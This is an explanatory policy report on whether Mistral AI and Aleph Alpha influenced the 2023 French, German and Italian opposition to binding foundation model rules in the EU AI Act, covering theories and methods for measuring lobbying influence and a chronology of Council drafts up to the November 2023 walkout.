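# How national champion AI firms shape their governments' negotiating positions on frontier model rules

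## The firms, the governments and the rules at stake

A national champion is a firm that a government supports with money, contracts or diplomacy as its country's contender in a strategic industry. Governments have long had champions in steel, cars and aircraft, and several now have one in artificial intelligence. Fortune (2026) counts South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems from local companies that offer an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The two European firms most relevant to this report are Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

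The governments that back such firms also negotiate the rules that bind them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for large general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against the same duties. The firms may have swayed the governments, or the governments may have wanted a home-grown industry anyway and would have taken the same position without any lobbying. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

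### What makes a firm a champion

A national champion is a firm that a government hopes will compete with foreign rivals in an industry the government thinks the country cannot do without. Size alone does not make a firm a champion. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland, is far bigger than Aleph Alpha, a start-up in which it holds a major stake, but people described Aleph Alpha as Germany's answer to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

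State ownership does not by itself make a firm a national champion. A publicly owned water utility, for example, competes with nobody abroad, and a champion may be wholly private. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compete Against the New Breed of National Champions*, some governments hold majority or minority stakes in their champions, but support increasingly takes less visible forms, such as preferred access to public finance, favourable government contracts and restrictions on foreign competitors. A champion's ownership can also change. Brazil's government created the aircraft maker Embraer as a state company in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential purchasing, and privatised it in 1994.

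Ownership matters for the study of influence because a government can instruct the managers of a company it owns. A private champion has its own shareholders and its own reasons to want a rule weakened, and it deals with ministers who have staked some of their reputation on its success. The firm and the government can therefore influence each other.

Governments can create a national champion in several ways. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the record of a meeting held by a group of mostly rich countries, mentions state aid, encouragement of domestic mergers and resistance to foreign takeovers. In 1968 the British government used research subsidies to merge several computer makers into one firm, ICL. In 2006 the Spanish government tried to keep the energy company Endesa out of foreign hands by backing its merger with another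 energy company, but failed. These measures are narrower than industrial policy in general, which also includes support that favours no particular firm, such as a research tax break that any company can claim.

In a background note for the OECD meeting, three economists judged the case for champions weak. They doubted that officials could pick winners, because many mergers had disappointed, and they found no evidence that foreign-owned companies bring fewer benefits to the countries where they operate. They also warned of rent-seeking, in which firms work to win favours from the state instead of improving their products. They acknowledged some successes, including Embraer and the Korean conglomerate Hyundai, but advised governments to prefer measures that give officials no power to favour individual companies. The economists had subsidies and mergers in mind, but lighter regulation can also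 be a favour, and it doesn't appear in a budget as a subsidy does.

### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. In the summer of 2022, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*, the insurance entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve had given the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page paper proposing a French state-backed AI non-profit. Samuelian-Werve then joined Mensch and his partners, and the group dropped the non-profit plan for a commercial one. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an early adviser and shareholder. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, calls O a co-founder and says that he led the company's lobbying.

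Mistral has received public money, but more of its funding is private. The French government holds an indirect stake, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is a shareholder. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, or about $24 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names the South Korean company Samsung Electronics as lead investor and lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new investors. American investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, also took part. One co-lead was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

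Contracts are harder to add up. Mistral has one with the French armed forces ministry. According to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, the largest public deal with a known price is a framework agreement of the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, worth up to €140 million over at most four years. It covers 40,000 Mistral licences at first, and possibly 100,000 later, for 19 organisations including the post office. Mistral's own share is less than the contract's full value because the contract went to two IT services companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter.

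The most visible support is diplomatic. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes Mistral as President Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation, a role too big for such a young company. Mensch denies that Mistral is Macron's personal project, but he grants that Macron has been "very helpful to the company" and compares this with the American president's promotion of American technology.

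Mistral trails the leading developers technically. It released its newest large model, Large 4, in October 2026. Based on the company's preliminary results, FrenchWeb judged the model competitive with Chinese open models on several tasks but below the best American systems. A month later, eNCA placed Mistral behind both its Chinese and American competitors. It is therefore debatable whether Mistral's models count as frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and rules that cover only the most capable models might not apply to them.

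That lag feeds the "sovereignty argument" that a country needs its own AI developers to avoid depending on foreign ones, and that rules must therefore spare them. The case for having domestic developers grew stronger in June 2026, when Washington cut off all foreign nations from the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks. eNCA reported that the cutoff alarmed Europeans. But the need for domestic developers justifies sparing them only if the rules would burden them enough to threaten their survival or progress, and the cutoff is not evidence of that.

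### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. It sells to companies and public bodies, and its backers have included major German companies such as the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. Meyer, writing during the 2023 dispute, called the German government an enthusiastic champion of the firm. This support seems to differ from France's support for Mistral in that political endorsement stands out, while the best-known funding comes from companies. With SAP and Bosch among the investors, a minister who listens to Aleph Alpha may also be listening to them, which makes it hard to tell which company is influencing the government.

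The firm has since given up building large language models of the ChatGPT kind and turned to specialised AI for businesses, according to Reuters (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). It still makes some models, and in October 2026 it released a language model called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a larger Canadian developer, announced a plan to combine, and Schwarz Group committed €500 million to Cohere's next funding round. In their joint statement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies promised "a globally competitive AI champion". The German and Canadian digital ministers were due to attend the press conference. Calling the deal a merger somewhat overstates the German side's position, since Mukherjee and Ersen cite a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Cohere's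 shareholders would get around 90% of the combined company. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the two firms signed their agreement in September. The company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval, and the firms expected to complete it before the end of 2026.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, spoke of a "Canadian-German champion", which stretches the idea of a national champion. Aleph Alpha's history is still useful for studying influence. If Germany's stance on model rules depended on the firm, it would probably have softened once the firm stopped building the largest models. If it held, it probably came from German industry at large or the government's own convictions.

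### How an EU law is made, and who can block one

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote, then each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text, and any deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council both approve it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Trilogues ran through the second half of that year.

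National governments vote on EU laws in the Council. The AI Act needed a qualified majority there, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) that together contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Germany has about 19% of the EU's people, France 15% and Italy 13%, or 47% together. If all three refuse, the other 24 states represent only 53% and fall well short of the population threshold. But the EU treaty also requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, so that a few big countries can't block everyone else. If fewer than four hold out, the majority counts as reached regardless of population.

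| States that refuse | Number of states | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 2 | 34% | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 4 | 47% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria and Czechia | 4 | 38% | Yes |

France, Germany and Italy therefore could not have blocked the AI Act without a fourth government, though even the smallest member state would have been enough. Without Italy, France and Germany would have needed at least two partners with a combined share of a little over 1% of the EU's population.

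Three such countries have more influence than the formal count suggests. Governments in the Council prefer consensus, and the government that chairs it is reluctant to force a vote against the Union's three largest economies when they could easily find a fourth opponent. Delay also helped the objectors. Meyer pointed out in November 2023 that the European elections of June 2024 left little time for a compromise, so delay alone put the law at risk. Parliament also had leverage, since no text could pass without it.

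### What frontier model rules require

Rules for frontier models place duties on the company that trains the model. Before release, the developer has to test the model, for example by checking whether it can help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon, and by having people try to get around its safeguards. It also has to assess what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, and what it will do about it. After release, it must report serious incidents to a public authority. It must also keep the model secure, above all its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

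The last of these duties applies differently to Mistral, because the company publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Theft is of little concern for those models. But a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards, so testing before release matters more.

Negotiators in 2023 mostly spoke of foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The final AI Act calls roughly the same thing a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Its stricter duties apply only to systemic-risk models, and a GPAI model is presumed to be one if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

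Lawmakers could also have regulated only the uses of models. In Meyer's example, the approach that France, Germany and Italy favoured would have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT, the application that people use, but not GPT-4, the model then underneath it. Model providers would have regulated themselves.

There is a reasonable case for regulating how models are used. The same model may draft a birthday card or screen job applicants, and only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. The company that deploys the system knows the setting, and regulating uses spares new developers some paperwork. Supporters of rules for the models themselves reply that a hospital or bank that buys access to a model cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and that a flaw in one model passes into every product built on it. The main disagreement is over whether some dangers exist before anyone has chosen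 a use. If a model can guide a novice through a cyberattack, rules for a list of high-risk applications will not address that danger, because the attacker will not register the use.

The choice also determines which businesses bear the regulatory burden. Duties on uses fall on businesses that build applications, which suits a firm that sells models to others. They suit Aleph Alpha less well, because a supplier of finished systems to public authorities would carry some of those duties. A rule that exempts all models is also a poorly targeted way to help a European firm catch up, since it exempts OpenAI's models along with Mistral's.

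### Access, position and outcome

To claim that a champion weakened safety rules is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Meetings, letters and shared personnel help show whether a firm had access to the people who set the government's position. Mistral had a former digital minister among its shareholders, which is a strong sign of access. Access alone does not establish influence, because ministers also meet many people whose advice they ignore.

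To tell whether a firm changed its government's position, one has to know what officials thought before the lobbying began and what else was pushing them the same way. A government that already disliked the rules may seek out a start-up to speak for a policy it has chosen, and from outside this looks much like a start-up persuading a government.

A change in a government's position may not change the safety provisions. The government can still lose in the trilogue, or win a concession on copyright or paperwork that leaves the safety duties as they were. Comparing the drafts with the final law shows whether a duty to test a model or report an incident was removed, reduced or transferred to somebody else.

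## Why a government might adopt its champion's position, and how influence can be measured

Political scientists have several explanations for why a government might defend one company's interests in an international negotiation, and only some of them require the company to persuade anyone.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments and also with the domestic groups whose support it needs, such as ministries, parties, industries and unions. Any agreement it reaches abroad must be accepted at home, which Putnam calls ratification. The term covers more than a vote in parliament. For example, ratification fails if unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with its lenders.

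A government's "win-set" is the set of deals that would be approved at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a large win-set also lets the other side press a negotiator for more concessions, whereas a negotiator with a small one can reply that the proposal would never be approved at home. If the win-set shrinks too far, no deal remains that both sides could accept.

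A champion can shrink its government's win-set. When the costs or benefits of an agreement are concentrated, Putnam expects the people most affected to have special influence over ratification. Safety duties for model developers fit that description because a handful of firms bear most of the cost, while the benefit is spread across hundreds of millions of people, few of whom will lobby the government about it.

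Ministers can also gain from a small win-set, the range of international agreements that could win approval at home. Telling other governments that a rule would ruin the country's only serious AI company is useful even to a minister who privately doubts it. A minister who repeats a champion's complaints may therefore be using them as a bargaining tactic as much as doing what the firm wants.

Putnam's main case shows how far a public position can be from a private one. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. Schmidt seemed reluctant in public to the end, but he privately favoured the stimulus and might never have got it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank without the summit. Germany had no single view, and Putnam recommends treating "the state" as a plural noun. On AI rules, too,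 a firm has changed less if it gains the support of a digital ministry that already agreed with it than if it persuades a sceptical justice ministry.

### How a firm's interests reach a ministry

Research on business power distinguishes instrumental power from structural power. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, describe instrumental power as direct and deliberate, exercised through lobbying, campaign donations or people placed in state institutions. Structural power requires no contact, because governments depend on companies for investment and jobs, so officials avoid what they expect business to dislike. Companies have more structural power when they can easily move abroad.

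Structural power is easy to overstate. Culpepper (2015) points out in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business loses. Babic and colleagues examine one such loss, a Dutch plan to abolish a dividend tax in 2018, which would have benefited several large multinationals but collapsed before it took effect. They also discuss political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's view that the threat of disinvestment is only a signal. It can put a problem on a government's agenda without indicating which policy to choose, and the choice then depends more on lobbying. On this view, structural power could explain why Paris worried about its AI industry, but not why it then made a demand about foundation models in particular.

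Mistral had little structural power of the ordinary kind in 2023. It was a few months old, and its departure would not have changed French unemployment. But ministers believed in what it might become. Babic and colleagues put such perceptions at the centre of their account, and the sovereignty argument is meant to shape them.

A government may also adopt its champion's position because it relies on the firm's expertise. A ministry with few people who understand how developers train models needs someone to explain what a proposed duty would cost, and the developer usually knows best. For *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, Padeiro (2024) interviewed seven national representatives who had worked on the law in the Council. Some valued companies' position papers because their own governments lacked the technical knowledge. Others thought the papers were lobbying presented as information,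 or complained that there were so many that they caused confusion. This reliance may deepen if few developers remain. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the high fixed cost of training pushes the market for the best models towards monopoly. They list regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they regulate, among the possible results. Their argument is economic and doesn't rest on data about influence.

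People also move between government and companies, a pattern known as the revolving door. A firm that hires a former minister, as Mistral did in effect with Cédric O, gets someone who knows which official drafts the text and which officials will take a call. But a former minister may agree with current ministers simply because they all served the same president.

The last mechanism is specific to the EU. Member states have to put EU law into practice at home, which is easier when the law resembles what they already do, so they try to "upload" their own policies to the EU level. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda 2024) applies a scheme by the political scientist Tanja Börzel to the AI Act. In this scheme, governments can push their own model, block or delay burdensome proposals, or stay neutral and build coalitions with both sides. Governments that delay may want to stop the law or to be compensated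 for accepting it. The scheme fits the 2023 dispute only loosely, because member states had hardly any national law on foundation models to upload, although France could upload an industrial strategy.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these incentives work. Suppose a rule for AI developers brings the Union 100 units of safety, of which France receives 15, and costs the French champion 20. France loses 5 units overall and opposes the rule, although the Union as a whole gains 80. If negotiators add a threshold that exempts the champion, and the rule still brings 80 units of safety, France receives the same 15% share, which is 12 units, bears no cost and supports the rule.

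| | France | Other member states | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule for every developer | 15 − 20 = −5 | 85 | 80 |
| Rule that exempts the champion | 12 | 68 | 80 |

The model predicts that governments will seek exemptions for their champions rather than no rules at all. France does better with the exempting rule than with no rule because it still benefits from the duties on other countries' developers. With these numbers, the exemption moves 17 units from the other member states to France and leaves the Union's total unchanged.

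In this example, France opposes the full rule without any lobbying, only because the cost falls at home. A firm could influence the government by changing its estimates. If the rule really cost the champion 10, France would gain 5 and support it, but France would oppose it if the firm convinced the ministry that the cost was 20. Lobbying could also change how much the government cares about the firm's costs. The calculation gives a unit of the firm's money the same weight as a unit of public safety, but a government that gave the firm's costs less than three-quarters of that weight would accept the full rule.

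Several things would change the prediction, most importantly a champion that expects to outgrow the threshold. If France thinks there is an 80% chance that its champion will soon be large enough for the rule to apply, the exempting rule has a 20% chance of being worth 12 units and an 80% chance of being worth −5. The average is −1.6, so France opposes even the exempting rule. This matters for AI because a company that wants to catch up with the frontier plans to cross any threshold set just below it.

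A threshold might also make France keener on strict rules, because duties that apply only to larger American rivals would give its champion an advantage that the table leaves out. Alternatively, the other governments could buy France's consent with a subsidy. More than 5 units would make the full rule better for France than no rule, but France would hold out for 17 if it thought it could get the exemption instead.

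In 2023, France, Germany and Italy favoured self-regulation, which is broader than the exemption the model predicts. The three governments may have expected their champions to grow, or asked for more than they hoped to get. They may also have had reasons unrelated to champions.

### Two ways to measure influence

Researchers using preference attainment compare what an actor asked for with the outcome, and credit the actor with more influence the closer the two match. The method's main advantage, according to Dür (2008) in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, is that it can detect influence that leaves no visible trace, such as secret lobbying or structural power. Researchers can also apply it to many cases at once.

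Researchers can apply the method to a government's position as well as to the final law. Dür describes a study in which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz examined 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. For each country, they recorded the responsible ministry's first position, the final national position and what various interest groups wanted. They measured a group's influence by how much closer the government moved to the group's position. For example, on an invented scale from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict duties), a firm might want 1 while the government moves from 7 to 3. The distance between them falls from 6 to 2, so the firm's score is 4.

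This is close to the test needed for champions, but the ministry's initial position is hard to establish. On many of the issues in that study, no group contested the ministry's position. The groups may not have cared, or the ministry may have written their wishes into its first draft, in which case the measure would miss their influence. For France, the most useful evidence would be a ministry's view of foundation models from before Mistral existed.

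The method's greatest weakness is that when a government and a firm want the same outcome for separate reasons, the firm looks influential even if it did nothing to bring that outcome about. Measuring how far the ministry's position moved helps only if nothing but the firm was moving it at the time.

Because others also lobby, comparing the outcome with what a firm wanted can overstate or understate the firm's influence. A small firm that wants the same thing as a far larger one will seem powerful. A firm that lobbies hard and only prevents something worse will seem to have failed, since the outcome is still far from what it wanted.

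Strategic opening demands cause a different error. A firm that would be content with 3 on the scale may ask for 0. If it gets 3, a researcher who takes the demand at face value will record a partial defeat, even though the firm got what it wanted. Governments also bargain this way, so a "concession" late in a trilogue may give up something the government never cared about.

The score also depends on what would have happened without a deal. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differed depending on whether they took account of that alternative. This matters for the AI Act because a firm that preferred no law would count even a mild one as a loss. Finally, simply counting wins gives every issue equal weight. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on only 20% of the issues, but those are the ones that matter most to it.

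Process tracing follows a single decision step by step and checks whether each step that a causal claim implies left evidence, in the right order. For a champion the chain might run like this:

- The firm states what it wants before the government takes that position.
- It reaches the officials who are responsible for the file.
- Those officials' drafts change afterwards and take up the firm's arguments or wording.
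- The government presses for the change in the Council, and the text of the law moves.

A ministry's draft that copies a firm's amendment would be much stronger evidence of influence than a long list of meetings, but researchers often have only weaker evidence. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and its role in the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the presence of its ideas in their decisions and the timing. This evidence supports her claim of influence, but it could have looked much the same if governments had already wanted a single market.

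The method typically fails when evidence of one step is missing. If the decisive conversation took place in private, a strict researcher will find a gap and conclude that there was no influence. Interviews can fill such gaps, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their impact, and officials have reason to deny that anyone swayed them. The amount of lobbying is also a poor guide to influence. Dür points out that the Commission probably anticipates how farmers will react to any reform of agricultural policy, so farm groups can be powerful without lobbying much. Other groups lobby noisily to please their members.

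Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and that preference attainment tends to overestimate it, and recommends combining the two methods. A third method, asking participants or experts who was influential, is simpler but measures reputation. In EU trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups.

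### Rival explanations

A government that moved towards its champion's position may have done so for another reason, the most obvious being lobbying by American technology firms. These firms also wanted lighter rules for foundation models, and they had far more money for lobbying than Mistral or Aleph Alpha. But their interests differ from those of a small European developer on exemptions. Six of the seven representatives Padeiro interviewed said the large American companies lobbied in ways that protected their dominance, particularly by supporting rules that would hold back smaller competitors. A government's request to exempt small developers is therefore stronger evidence of its champion's influence than a request for lighter rules for everyone, which either group could have prompted.

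Ministers may also believe that regulation stifles new industries. If so, we would expect them to have taken the same position before the firm existed, and on laws in which the firm has no stake. A firm can still matter to such ministers without changing their minds, by giving them a good example or a precise amendment.

Older industrial policy would produce similar behaviour. Governments were building computer champions in the 1960s, as Britain did with ICL, and a state with that habit might protect whichever AI company emerged. It would then have defended a different domestic firm if that one had emerged instead. Evidence that the government planned a domestic AI industry before the champion existed would support this explanation.

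The last rival explanation is a general turn against regulation, which should also show up in laws unrelated to AI and in countries without a champion. Champions alone do not easily explain why Italy joined France and Germany, since it had no model developer as prominent as theirs. Italy may have been following its larger partners, or all three governments may have been responding to the same change in political mood.

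These causes can work together. A minister who dislikes regulation is easier to lobby, and a champion's complaints are more persuasive when other companies make them too. It is then useful to ask what would have been different without the champion, which may be only one clause or the timing of an objection.

### What studies of AI policy have found

There is good evidence that businesses wanted lighter AI rules than other groups did. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to a consultation the Commission held in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. About 40% came from companies and business associations. Respondents rated the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement, including human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. The predicted average was 4.18 for business, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72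 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses were still far from rejecting rules altogether.

The gap between business and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Governments with a potential champion may therefore face a sharper conflict at home, which fits Putnam's account of the domestic table. But Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations wanted, not whether they got it. The consultation also took place three years before the dispute over foundation models, so it can't show what Mistral wanted or how the French government responded.

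*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that industry can capture US regulators through the information it supplies in public comments alone. The study collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

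The word "alone" matters because a company with direct access to a minister doesn't need citations, and a citation count can't show which comments officials believed. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, and then rejected them.

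Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) argue in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, though it can protect its interests when there is little conflict between interest groups. The AI Act caused plenty of conflict, which is a reason to ask for specific evidence before crediting any company with a change to the law.

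Padeiro comes closest to that question, in a master's thesis on how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied national representatives in the Council. Padeiro concludes that they significantly shaped the Act, particularly on transparency, risk categories and data privacy. The interviews are valuable because the interviewees took part in the negotiations, but there were only seven, all anonymous, and they disagreed about whether lobbying had delayed the Act. Padeiro also assumed from the start that lobbying had influenced the Act and set out to show how.

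One of the thesis's conclusions shows the danger of inferring influence from a match between what companies wanted and what was adopted. Two interviewees said that the companies had pushed for rules that vary with the level of risk, and Padeiro counts the adoption of that approach as a lobbying success. But the Commission had already built its April 2021 proposal around levels of risk. The companies may have influenced the Commission earlier, but their later lobbying in the Council can't have produced an approach that was in the draft from the start.

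One representative told Padeiro that lobbying by the large technology companies had led the Council to leave regulating general-purpose AI to later secondary legislation. That description fits the Council's December 2022 position better than the final law. If the account is right, American companies had helped soften the governments' position four months before Mistral was founded. Aleph Alpha, which is older than Mistral, could still have played a part.

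## The negotiating documents of 2023: how France, Germany and Italy came to oppose binding rules

France, Germany and Italy all voted for the Council's position of December 2022, which would have applied some binding requirements to general-purpose AI. Eleven months later they asked the other negotiators to drop binding rules for foundation models. How far each government had moved depends on what it had accepted before, and the evidence on that is much better for France than for Germany or Italy.

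### What the governments had accepted by the end of 2022

The Commission's original draft of April 2021 had no provisions on general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in a chronology written during the dispute, traces the first ones to Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021. Slovenia's draft applied to a general-purpose system only once someone used it for a purpose the law covered, which is close to what France, Germany and Italy asked for two years later.

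France took the chair in January 2022. On 13 May its officials circulated a new draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), which deleted Slovenia's article and proposed duties for any general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants. The provider would have had to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and make the system accurate, robust and secure. It would also have assessed its own compliance and kept the paperwork for ten years.

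A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* therefore slightly overstates the proposal when it describes it as regulating foundation models regardless of how people use them.

The French draft applied to pre-trained models and open-source software as well as finished products. This makes it hard to argue that France had always wanted rules only for applications. The draft also exempted micro, small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law generally means those with fewer than 250 employees. Mistral, founded eleven months after the draft, would almost certainly have qualified in 2023. If France had only wanted to shield a young company from binding rules, it could have returned to this text.

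The country holding the presidency is supposed to find a compromise that the others can accept, so its draft is an imperfect guide to what its government wants. French officials may have written what they thought would pass. In November 2023, France's mission in Brussels told TIME that France had defended "proportionate and balanced regulation" since the beginning of the negotiations. The 2022 draft fits that description, but the description is broad enough to fit almost any draft.

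Czechia took over the Council presidency from France in July 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains the final version Czechia negotiated. Certain high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified how they would apply in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation over which member states would "keep the final say". In practice, this was softer at the outset than the French approach because providers would not have had to do anything until the implementing act existed, although Taylor Wessing considers the Czech approach stricter.

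The member states' ambassadors agreed to this unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers did the same on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two dates.

In a statement attached to its vote, Germany supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects", according to the Council of the European Union's record. The statement doesn't name those aspects, but refers to written comments Germany had sent on 8 November. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) likewise reported that Germany did not regard the matter as final. If the written comments objected to duties for general-purpose AI, German opposition began a year before the dispute and before ChatGPT was released. If they concerned something else, such as police use of facial recognition, Germany's position on those duties changed later. For Italy, the vote is the only baseline.

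### The tiered proposal

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It added an article with duties for all foundation models, whatever their eventual use, whereas the Council had focused on systems that might be used in high-risk settings. The two sides opened their trilogue the same day and met again on 18 July, mostly to settle easier matters.

The idea of tiers came from the Commission, which suggested it orally at the third trilogue on 2 and 3 October, according to an account relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face further requirements such as external audits.

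Spain, which then held the Council presidency, put a fuller version on paper on 17 October, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It had three parts:

- Providers of every foundation model would have transparency duties.
- Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce risks, and let outside experts attack the model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. A new EU body, the AI Office, would vet the experts and receive their results. Independent auditors would check compliance after release.
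- Providers of general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would have similar duties to manage risk and allow red-teaming. Both figures were provisional.

Spain used "very capable" to mean models beyond the current state of the art. Nobody had a reliable measure of capability, so Spain suggested using the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold set to catch the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider whose model was above the threshold could argue that it didn't belong in the category. The AI Office could suspend a model as a last resort.

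Taylor Wessing expected the heavier duties to fall mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. On that reading, the proposal would have spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha most of the burden unless they caught up.

The governments had not endorsed any of this. Spain asked them only for "early feedback" and planned to return for a proper mandate before the trilogue of 6 December. As chair, Spain reported that it had consulted them between 4 and 12 October and addressed all their concerns, but this was its own assessment. Taylor Wessing and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* both call the later opposition a "U-turn". The word fits a comparison with the French draft of 2022, but it fits the tiered proposal badly because no government had voted for it.

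After the fourth trilogue on 24 October, a deal on tiers looked likely. On the same day the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement on the Spanish proposal, together with Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, Lengoo and Nyonic. Spain had sent the proposal to governments under restricted distribution a week earlier, so Aleph Alpha was well informed, but so many Council papers leak that this is only weak evidence of privileged access.

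In late October the French, German and Italian economy ministers met in Rome to discuss a common approach to AI. Spain still went ahead on 5 November with a draft legal text that set transparency duties for all foundation models and required registration in an EU database, audits and an assessment of systemic risks for the most powerful ones. Two days later, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce some of the duties, with the power to demand access to a model.

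### The walkout of 10 November

Accounts of the breakdown that followed differ on the date and type of meeting. Taylor Wessing places it in a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, which it says Parliament's representatives ended two hours early. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) places it in a trilogue on 10 November.

Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on the AI Act on Friday 10 November 2023. The best witness is Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, who spoke of "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room" in an interview the following Wednesday for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on Monday 13 November, gives the same day and describes the meeting as a technical trilogue, a working session between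 the political ones. It could not have been a meeting of the working party, which belongs to the Council and where Parliament had no seat. Table.Media reports that Parliament's side left because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate.

Taylor Wessing seems to have merged two meetings. Governments attacked the tiered proposal in the working party on 9 November, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of the technical trilogue on 10 November, when it was clear that Spain could no longer speak for the Council. Only Taylor Wessing gives the 9 November date, so it is less certain than the other.

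Reports also differ on who was objecting. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that France and Germany led the resistance and argued that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer. Mangin, in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wrote that several member states objected, and named France and Germany. The news site Euractiv said France led the opposition, with support from Germany and Italy.

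That Friday, Zenner thought the law had at most a 10% chance of passing. By Wednesday he put the odds at about even, and Spain was talking directly to the governments that objected, trying to find something Parliament could accept.

### The non-paper, clause by clause

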